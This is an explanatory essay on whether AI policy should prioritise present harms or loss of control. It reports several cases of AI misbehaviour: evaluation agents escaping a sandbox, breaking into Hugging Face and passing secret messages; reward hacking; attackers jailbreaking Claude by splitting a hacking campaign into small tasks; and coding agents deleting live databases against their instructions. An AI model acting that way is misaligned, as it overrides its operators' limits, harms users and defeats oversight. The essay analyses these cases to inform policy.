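# Harms from present AI systems and the risk of losing control of AI: which should policy address first?

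## What is being compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do harm. Criminals use them to defraud people, chatbots give bad advice, and public agencies rely on automated decisions that discriminate. Many researchers also fear that more capable systems could act against the wishes of the people who run them, and that nobody could then stop the systems. Governments have limited money, staff and political attention, and since 2023 researchers, companies and campaigners have argued in public over which problem governments should address first. In this dispute, "present harm" means harm that people have already observed from AI systems in use, whatever its size.

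Two events from 2026 show how different the problems look. In May, Deborah Del Mastro of San Francisco took a call from someone who claimed to have kidnapped her adult daughter. She heard what seemed to be her daughter's voice, sobbing and apologising, and wired $5,400 to several places in Mexico. Then she phoned her daughter, who was at work. The voice was probably a clone, which software can make from a few seconds of recorded speech, though Good Morning America's *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice* (2026) describes the use of AI only as suspected. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public log of such events. Its *AI Voice Cloning Scam Defrauds Florida Woman of $15,000* (2025) classifies a very similar case as an AI "incident", an event in which an AI system caused harm. The OECD calls an event that plausibly could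 have caused harm a "hazard".

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI systems in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep them off real networks. The systems escaped and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called this a "warning shot" and evidence that such systems can take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

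The question is which of the two cases lawmakers should have in mind when they write rules for AI, because the remedies differ. The culprit in the phone call is a person, so the obvious remedies are fraud law, checks at banks and duties on the firms that sell voice cloning. Nobody intended the harm in the break-in, and the remedies there concern how companies train, contain and monitor their systems, including systems they never release.

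### How a language model becomes an agent

Most of the systems in dispute are language models or depend on one. Developers build them in stages, which Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) describe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report is a survey by more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international bodies. Developers start with a neural network, a large web of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and at first the weights hold nothing useful.

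In pre-training, developers run text through the network, which predicts each next fragment. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real fragment and adjusts the network's weights slightly to make a similar mistake less likely. This continues for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples. Nobody programs the resulting skills by hand, which is one reason even the developers understand the network's inner workings poorly.

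Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers may train it further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores can come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs. A shortcut that passes the check without completing the task as intended gets the same score as a proper solution. Researchers call using such shortcuts "reward hacking".

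At this point the model still only produces text. To make it act, developers surround it with ordinary software, known as scaffolding. Suppose a user wants to know why a program crashes. The model writes a command to open the error log. The scaffolding runs the command and feeds the result back to the model as new input. The model writes another command based on that result, and the loop continues until the model produces a final answer. If the scaffolding gives it access to a browser, a command line or a payment account, the same model can shop, send email or rewrite a company's code. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using such tools. A person can approve every step, but the design doesn't require it, so an agent's error can do damage before anyone has a chance to review it.

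### Three claims about present systems

A common argument for addressing present harms first relies on three separate claims about today's AI systems: they have no will of their own, they exist inside computers, and they can do only what they learned in training. Evidence for one claim may not support the others.

The claim about will concerns independent agency, which a system has if it acts on aims that no user, operator or developer set. Working unsupervised for a long time is not enough. An agent that spends three days fixing a bug at its user's request is still serving the user's aim, even if the user never checks on it. The July agents are a harder case. OpenAI's first account, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026), described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. OpenAI had given them that aim but had not allowed the means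 they used to pursue it. A month later, OpenAI added that agents had also adopted goals from one another.

Present language-model agents act roughly only in software, but this is less reassuring than it seems because much of the physical world depends on software. An agent's software environment consists of the programs, files, accounts and networks that it can read from or act on. Software moves money and carries instructions to power grids and water plants. Del Mastro's caller did not need to be in the same country. The particular environment matters more than the restriction to software. Bengio and colleagues break it down into the importance of the systems that an AI system touches, the channels through which it can reach them, and the actions that its operators have authorised. A customer-service chatbot scores low on all three. An agent with access to a cloud-computing account could,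 in principle, rent new machines or copy model weights out.

The claim that training bounds a system is the most ambiguous of the three. The weak version is true, since whatever a model does depends on the weights that training produced. The strong version holds that a system only reproduces or recombines behaviour learned in training, and so cannot form aims of its own. An experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite illustrates the difference. Researchers trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Training had produced behaviour that nobody wanted. OpenAI gives a similar explanation for the secret messages that its agents exchanged before the break-in. It believes the habit spread from training in which agents were allowed to cooperate.

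So even if everything an AI system does came from training, it does not follow that the system can have no aims except ours. A sceptic can answer that going to a fixed spot in a game is a habit and hardly an aim, which seems fair in the coin example. The objection becomes harder to defend as the behaviour gets more flexible, and where to draw the line depends partly on what "aim" means.

The underlying problem is usually called misalignment, which means that a system pursues goals that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. The coin experiment is a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong goal from its training examples. Misalignment can also arise because developers reward the wrong thing. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct but did not make the answers more correct.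 Neither problem requires a system to be conscious or malicious.

### Classes of risk, and loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has three classes of risk, and they sort harms by cause.

Malicious use, or misuse, is harm that a person brings about on purpose with an AI system. Fraud belongs here, along with intimate images made without consent, manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunction is harm from a system that fails to do what its developer and user intended, for instance by inventing facts or writing faulty code. Systemic risk arises from the wide use of AI across society and needs no single failure: examples are the loss of jobs, or a decline in people's ability to think a question through for themselves. (European Union law uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models.)

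This scheme does not separate present harms from future ones. Each class contains some harms with a long record and others that nobody has yet seen. By design, the scheme concentrates on risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI. None of its eight headings covers the treatment of workers who label training data or the concentration of corporate power, both of which matter a good deal to people who want present harms dealt with first.

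Loss of control is classed as a malfunction, as are invented facts. Bengio and colleagues define it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. It would require three conditions. The systems would need sufficient capabilities, such as carrying out long plans and evading oversight. They would need a propensity to use those capabilities against human control, through either misalignment or someone's instructions. And people would have to deploy them where the systems had, or could get, the access to do damage. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that the systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities.

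This definition covers active loss of control. In passive loss of control, people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer direct what happens, even though no system has disobeyed anyone. Loss-of-control scenarios vary in severity, and only the most severe pose an existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) has since defined loss of control more broadly, as any case where humans cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. It comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up. Under this definition, a system that its owners could not reliably stop for a week might qualify, even if they then regained control easily. The panel found that a misaligned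 goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in the July break-in, though it did not predict severe loss of control. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and is also the first-named author of the February report, so the two definitions do not come from rival groups. The narrower definition seems more useful for ranking risks, because it reserves the term for an outcome that would be very hard to reverse, and events like the July break-in can then count as evidence of how likely that outcome is.

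### Time and independence are separate questions

The common contrast between "present harms" and "rogue AI" combines two distinctions. One is when the harm happens, and the other is whether an AI system acts independently, meaning it takes harmful steps that nobody directed. Together, these distinctions give four cases.

| | Without independent action by the AI system | With independent action by the AI system |
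|---|---|---|
| **Present** | Deepfake fraud, such as the call to Del Mastro | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| **Future** | A pandemic that a person engineers with AI help | An AI takeover |

A deepfake is AI-generated sound or imagery of people saying or doing things they never said or did. An AI takeover would be loss of control on the scale of a whole society. In the other future case, a person uses AI to help make a biological or chemical weapon, which does not require the AI to misbehave. General-purpose systems can already supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, added safeguards to new releases because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it remains difficult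 to judge how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would still hinder a novice.

Most of the debate compares deepfake fraud with AI takeover, and an argument that works for that pair may fail for the rest of the table. Someone who is certain that AI systems will never have aims of their own has a reason to discount a takeover, but not an engineered pandemic. Someone who wants policy to follow harm that has already happened must include the break-in as well as the fraud. "Independent action" is also a weaker notion than independent agency. The July agents took steps that no one directed, but that doesn't settle whose aims they were serving.

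The table does not show how large or how probable each harm is, and some harms do not fit neatly into it. A biased hiring system and passive loss of control both belong on the left, although neither requires anyone to intend harm. Some remedies also apply to more than one cell. For example, resilience, the ability of institutions and infrastructure to absorb harm and recover from it, helps whatever the source.

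### How the dispute took shape in 2023

Scholars had long debated existential risk from AI, but the public took little notice until the spring of 2023, when that changed within about ten weeks. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The letter, which eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures, raised concerns about propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as the risk of humanity losing control of its civilisation.

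The first prominent reply came on 31 March from four researchers whose 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models is the letter's first reference. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) called the harms of AI "real and present" and traced them to the people and corporations that deploy it. They named the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" "misattributes agency" and so draws attention away from the builders. They also wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. That is too strong, because the letter included proposals for liability for harm caused by AI and for watermarks on synthetic media, a proposal they endorsed. However, it did not address exploited workers or the taking of data.

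On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers added that it was crucial to address the harms people were already suffering, but the statement itself, which was what people read, did not mention those harms.

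Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They granted that progress in AI might have raised the chance of a system going rogue, but held that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. They wrote that whatever a rogue AI might do, a "rogue human" with AI's help would probably do much sooner. Another early reply, the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, argued that focusing on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to the people whom AI affects today. That June, an editorial in the journal Nature, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to race and weakens the case for regulating the industry. Price and Connelly (2023) soon objected to the editorial in *Nature and the Machines*.

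In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) list five complaints about warnings of existential risk from AI: the risks are speculative, and the warnings draw attention away from real harms, are a manoeuvre to avoid regulation, keep society from enjoying the benefits of AI, and feed hype. Some of these complaints concern the risk itself and others concern the people who talk about it, so the extinction risk could be real and the statement could still serve its corporate signatories. Sætra and Danaher also cite a 1989 article on risk management that describes two errors in thinking about existential risk: failing to perceive a real one and imagining one that doesn't exist. The organisers of the extinction statement feared the first error, and their critics feared the second.

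## What harm present AI systems do, and how it happens

AI systems produce text, images, sounds, scores and matches, which cause harm only when someone or something acts on them. This happens in four main ways: a person believes the output, an institution bases a decision on it, a criminal uses it against a victim, or a connected computer system carries it out as a command. The distinction matters for policy because people can stop the harm at different points in each.

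### A person believes it

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet after reading that table salt was bad for him. He said he learned from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, that bromide could replace chloride. It can for some purposes, such as cleaning, but bromide is poisonous when eaten over a long period. He bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He then went to an emergency department, convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him, and began to hallucinate. His blood contained far more bromide than normal, and he spent three weeks in hospital.

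The medical part of this chain is well established, since doctors have known for a century that bromide causes such symptoms. The chatbot's role is less certain, because the man's doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT a similar question, its answer included bromide and said that context mattered, but gave no health warning. He might have found the same idea on a website, though a website would probably have told him what the substitution was for.

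How often models get facts wrong depends heavily on the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, gives two measures. When models summarised news articles, the 15 best performers added false information in 1.8% to 5.4% of summaries. In a test of 26 models on difficult factual questions, models without the right answer gave a wrong one instead of admitting ignorance in 22% to 94% of cases, depending on the model. Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs this second test, has since measured rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November. So developers can apparently reduce guessing a great deal, though not all of them have. None of these rates measures how often a wrong answer leads somebody to do something dangerous.

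Chatbots' medical errors are hard to trace because people usually ask them for advice in private. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in a California court over her death. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to taper off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive.

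Errors in legal work come to light more easily, because opponents and judges look up the cases that lawyers cite. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a claim for about £89 million against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The claimant had done legal research with AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded more than 500 court decisions about such invented material in a public list. The usual damage is wasted time and a fine for the lawyer, but errors have also appeared in judges' rulings. In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors such as invented quotations, and both later told the Senate that members of their staff had used AI to draft them.

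#### Chatbots and self-harm

The most serious allegations against chatbots concern suicide, and they usually involve a relationship that developed over months. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from the people close to him when he wrote about his mental health (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). In an earlier case against Character.AI, a judge had already let most of a family's claims proceed and rejected the argument that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech.

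More suits followed, and in January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered 13 of them to proceed together (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). That August the court was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). In October the law group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three further suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

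Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and a federal lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. In April 2026 a judge allowed the case to continue, but the ruling was procedural, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI had objected to a second lawsuit over the same deaths.

None of these rulings decides whether a chatbot caused a death. That will be difficult to prove, because suicide rarely has a single cause and people who confide in a chatbot at length may already be at higher risk. But the plaintiffs have an unusual form of evidence in the chat logs, which preserve what the system wrote and when, so a court can at least examine the exchange.

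OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that, with ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, these percentages amount to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

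The 1.2 million figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. About one American adult in twenty has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, according to federal surveys, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will receive messages from many such people. Some may have benefited from writing to it. The estimate is also uncertain. When a condition is rare, even an accurate detector flags many people who don't have it, and OpenAI warns that small changes in method could change the numbers considerably.

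How often ChatGPT answers such people badly would matter more. OpenAI estimates that an update to its GPT-5 model cut the rate of unsatisfactory answers in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it did not publish the rate in real use before or after the update, so outsiders cannot calculate how many bad answers remain. On deliberately difficult test conversations, the updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, against 77% for the previous version. The standard for a good answer is also uncertain, because the clinicians who graded answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

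Companion chatbots, which companies sell as friends or partners, can also behave harmfully. According to Stanford HAI's summary, a study of more than 35,000 conversation excerpts from an online community of Replika users found abuse, harassment and encouragement of self-harm. The chatbot sometimes started the behaviour and sometimes went along with it. Users tend to share striking conversations, so the excerpts show that this happens, but not how often.

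### An institution decides by it

In the cases above, the output often hurt the person who believed it. When an institution relies on AI, the harm falls on somebody else, who may never learn that a computer was involved.

In February 2025 a woman in Manhattan reported that a delivery man had exposed himself to her. The police took a still from grainy security footage and ran it through facial recognition software, which compares a face with stored photographs and returns the closest matches. One match was Trevis Williams. Detectives put his picture in a photo line-up, the woman picked him out, and in April they arrested him. The New York Times reported in August that Williams was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described. Phone data placed him roughly 12 miles away at the time of the incident. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors dropped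 the case in July.

The software found similar faces, which is roughly what its makers designed it to do. The trouble came from how the police used the result. A line-up normally tests a suspicion that detectives formed on other grounds. Williams was in this one because he looked like the man in the footage, so it isn't surprising that the witness picked him, and her choice added little independent evidence. The police department tells detectives in its own notices that a match is not sufficient reason for an arrest. In practice, the detectives treated the line-up as sufficient reason, and nobody checked where Williams had been.

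Williams is Black, and there is some reason to think that such errors affect some racial groups more than others. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 facial recognition algorithms. Many wrongly matched pairs of Asian or African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as pairs of white faces, although the gap was much smaller for some of the most accurate algorithms. Those algorithms are now old, and a single arrest isn't enough to tell whether bias contributed to it.

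The best-documented case of large-scale discrimination is an older one from the Netherlands, where the tax authority for years used a risk-scoring model to select childcare benefit applications for closer inspection. One of the factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the high-scoring applications without being told why the model had picked them. Many families had to repay everything they had received, often because of small paperwork errors, and the wider scandal affected tens of thousands of parents. The government resigned over it in January 2021. Much of the cruelty came from the repayment rules and how officials applied them, and the model directed that treatment disproportionately at immigrants.

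Employers now use similar tools to sort job applications. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through systems supplied by the software company Workday, and alleges that its screening discriminated against him on grounds including age and race. In May 2025 a federal judge let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40 as well. The court has not found that Workday discriminated. Rejected applicants can seldom tell whether a tool discriminated against them, because detecting a pattern requires data on thousands of applications, which employers and their suppliers hold.

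### A criminal uses it

After Joann Fabrics, an American craft retailer, filed for bankruptcy in January 2025, criminals put up websites that copied its branding, design and catalogue and advertised deep discounts, according to Stanford HAI. Customers expected a closing-down sale, so the prices seemed believable. Shoppers entered their addresses and card details, the goods never arrived, and many later found that thieves had their card numbers. Even careful people missed the difference on a phone, where the web address is hard to see.

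Fake shops are much older than AI, but they used to take some skill and effort to build. With current tools a criminal can copy a real site in minutes, translate it into several languages and put up dozens of variants without writing any code. That makes it worthwhile to imitate smaller brands, which have less money to watch for copies. (It does not establish that AI built any particular Joann site.)

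In other schemes the AI output itself deceives the victim. Fraudsters in China used deepfake videos of the actor Jin Dong to persuade fans, mostly older women, that they were in a private relationship with him. Some sent money, and one nearly divorced her husband.

#### The FBI's figures

The most specific official figures on AI and fraud come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the first of the bureau's annual reports on internet crime complaints to cover AI. In 2025 the bureau received about a million complaints, with losses of $20.9 billion. Of these, 22,364 mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 2% of the complaints and 4% of the losses.

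| Complaints to the FBI that mention AI, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632 million |
| Fraud through business email | 135 | $30 million |
| Romance fraud and similar deceptions | 626 | $19 million |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million |
| Ransomware | 16 | $0 |

Investment fraud accounts for about 70% of the money lost. Typically, a fake celebrity or executive recommends a scheme in a video, or a text generator carries on thousands of slightly different conversations with possible investors at once. Calls that use the cloned voice of a relative in distress, like the one Deborah Del Mastro received, cost victims a little over $5 million, well under 1% of the AI-related total. The best-known form of AI fraud therefore seems to be financially minor.

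The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if the information in it refers to AI. This would presumably include an ordinary swindle in which criminals promised profits from an AI trading program, but it leaves out every victim who did not notice that a voice or text was synthetic, and fewer people notice as imitations improve. The FBI thinks that many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI was involved. It did not use the label in earlier years, so the figures cannot show a trend. Nor do they show how much of the money criminals would have stolen without AI, which lawmakers would need to know to judge how much rules on AI could prevent.

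#### Cyberattacks and sexual images

AI also helps people break into computers. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a report by Anthropic, describes how a group used the company's model Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. The attackers told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm and split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent one at a time. Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers succeeded in a small number of cases, and were slowed down when Claude reported finding passwords that did not work. Anthropic is the only source for most of this and has a commercial interest in how people see Claude's abilities, although the account also shows its safeguards failing.

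Making sexual images of people without their consent takes even less skill than fraud. Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X discovered that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real people. A user could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and the edited picture would appear publicly under her post. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that it had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate covers sexualised images in general, so the number of real people depicted without their consent is unknown and presumably lower. X first limited the feature to paying subscribers and then announced that it would block such edits of real people.

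Users asked for these images, but the company had built a tool that would make and immediately publish them. Grok had already produced antisemitic posts and praise of Adolf Hitler in July 2025, after an update relaxed its filters. A determined abuser can turn to other software, but most people use whatever tool is easily available, so a developer's choices about defaults can probably change the amount of this harm considerably.

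Financial loss is a particularly poor measure of the harm from AI-related crimes against children. In 2025, the FBI received 214 complaints about crimes against children that mentioned AI, and the recorded losses totaled $9,866.

### A connected system executes it

An AI agent can cause harm without anyone believing its output or making a decision. The computer that receives the agent's command checks that the agent has permission and then runs the command.

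On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted a storage volume at PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car-rental firms manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Nobody had asked it to. The company was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The next day, the company's founder, Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine job in the "staging" environment, a copy of the system that programmers use for tests, when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It deleted the volume to try to fix the problem.

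The agent needed a key to delete the volume. It searched the files and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this key to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the company's entire account at Railway, the firm that hosted its data. The agent sent Railway a one-line command, and Railway's system accepted the key and deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. The volume turned out to hold the live database, and the backups that PocketOS could see disappeared along with it, all within nine seconds.

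The next morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this reply a confession, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because a model composes such an explanation after the event in the same way it composes any other text. Both sides quote the same command, which is better evidence.

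Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume by hand on Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but commands that came directly from other programs took effect immediately. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a key could do, while Abdelwahab lists more limited kinds of key that already existed and concedes that Railway had not made the choice obvious. Railway also kept separate disaster backups and eventually recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* confirms. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands from programs.

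So the model made a bad guess, and three ordinary weaknesses turned the guess into an outage. The key was too powerful, it lay in a file that the agent could read, and the deletion was immediate. Correcting any one of them would have prevented most of the damage, whatever the model did. Written rules did not help. Crane's setup told the agent not to run destructive commands that the user had not requested, and his conclusion was that instructions to a model are advice, so the enforcement has to sit in the systems that receive its commands. (How far agents also act against instructions in tests is a separate matter.)

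There have been other cases like PocketOS. In July 2025 an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives. An agent asked to renumber pages deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware (*Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). In October 2026 an agent reportedly erased the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). These losses are mostly small and sometimes reversible, but that is due in good part to luck about what the agent could access, and companies are giving agents access to more.

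### Jobs

Unemployment doesn't fit any of these routes neatly, because a system can eliminate people's jobs while working exactly as its developer and buyer intended. Researchers also disagree about unemployment more than about any other present harm.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of harm to employment. The researchers used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, and sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could do. In the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% relative to less exposed work after late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar decline. Because the study compared workers within the same firms, a general slump at some companies can't easily explain the result. The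 researchers suggest that AI more readily replaces beginners' book knowledge than older colleagues' experience.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots did no better or worse on pay or hours than those who did not, and the data were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than about 1%. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale University found no clear disruption across the whole American labour market in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived.

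These findings can all be true. A fall in hiring among the youngest workers in a few occupations is too small to show up in national totals, and Danish employers may simply have behaved differently. The main disagreement is over what caused the fall. American technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, only months before ChatGPT appeared, and beginners usually suffer first when hiring slows. Comparing workers within the same firm answers part of this objection, but a firm cutting costs may cut junior programmers before junior nurses for reasons unrelated to AI.

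All three studies use data from 2025 or earlier, when far fewer companies relied on agents. They are decent evidence that chatbots did not cause mass unemployment in their first three years, but weak evidence about how agents affect employment now.

### Counting incidents

Two public databases try to count AI incidents of every kind. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. It recorded fewer than 100 in every year before 2022. The OECD's monitor found 435 in January 2026 alone, its highest monthly figure, with a six-month average of 326. Stanford HAI attributes the gap between the two databases to their methods. Human editors at the AI Incident Database check each submission against a threshold for AI's involvement, so its records are more reliable but appear more slowly and are skewed towards English-language news. The OECD's software collects news reports automatically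 in many languages.

Both databases depend on the press, and the PocketOS case shows how that can affect their records. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", although Railway later recovered the data. The entry is dated three days after the event, and AI wrote its summary. One of the reports behind the AI Incident Database's record, Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday. These errors are small. A more serious problem is that the entries exist because Crane wrote an angry post that spread widely. If a screening program wrongly rejected thousands of people, neither database would record it unless a journalist or a court took up their case.

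Each incident also counts once, whether a professor loses some lecture notes or a country's poorest families lose their benefits. The totals therefore don't measure how much harm AI does, and differences between categories of incident partly reflect what editors find newsworthy.

Reported AI incidents rose 55%, from 233 to 362. Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 300 million to more than 800 million. If incidents per use were constant and the press reported them all, the count should have risen much faster. These figures don't show whether AI became safer or more dangerous, since reporters may have lost interest in the more routine failures. Calculating a useful incident rate would require the number of uses for each kind of system, which companies rarely publish.

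A survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey does not depend on news reports, and its results are less dramatic. The share of organisations that reported any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Incidents seem to be concentrating in certain organisations, perhaps the heaviest users, rather than spreading generally. The survey relies on what managers notice and are willing to admit, and it left out China.

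Even a perfect count would not establish what caused each harm. Few cases are as clear as PocketOS, where the command that deleted the database was logged. Attributing a suicide, a fraud or a lost job to AI requires judging what would have happened without it, and news reports and complaint forms don't contain that information.

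## The case for dealing with present harms first

Many people who want governments to address present harms first accept that AI could become far more dangerous, but they dispute how high that danger should rank. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group that investigates automated decisions. The group takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the "outsized attention" given to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds humans in most domains, when "highly capable models already demand urgent governance". *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, advises policymakers to spend "the bulk of their time and energy" on more urgent risks. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues supported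 some research on extinction risk but did not want governments to make it a global priority.

The dispute intensified again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, warned that AI could end humanity. His warning spread further than earlier ones, and Fortune (2026) suggested that the break-in at Hugging Face had prepared the public for it by providing a "tangible example" of AI going rogue. Critics replied within days, among them the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thought Coxon well placed to report what people inside the companies believe but rejected his forecast. He added in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) that constant attention to "end-of-the-world fantasies" had made AI's real harms worse.

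The case for dealing with present harms first rests on four arguments, about evidence, responsibility, feasibility and power. People often treat these as a single argument, but one can be sound even if another is not.

### Evidence

One argument for addressing present harms first is that governments should act where they have the strongest evidence that they can prevent harm. Present harms have identifiable victims, and a regulator can check whether a remedy works. An AI takeover would require a long series of developments that nobody has observed.

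Richards and colleagues ask how a superintelligent AI could kill everyone. They begin with how species have wiped out other species by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment. Superior intelligence was not the deciding factor. For example, the spread of plants in the Late Devonian changed the atmosphere and probably helped to cause a mass extinction of animals, even though many of those animals were presumably more intelligent than plants.

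Richards and colleagues argue that AI can't do any of these things at present. It depends on people to mine metals, build chip factories and run power stations, so a superintelligent system would have a reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only in a fully automated economy, and robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. It could kill people with weapons of mass destruction only if governments gave it control of them. Richards and colleagues call these steps "checkpoints" and argue that people would see each one coming and could intervene, so governments can wait until the danger is closer.

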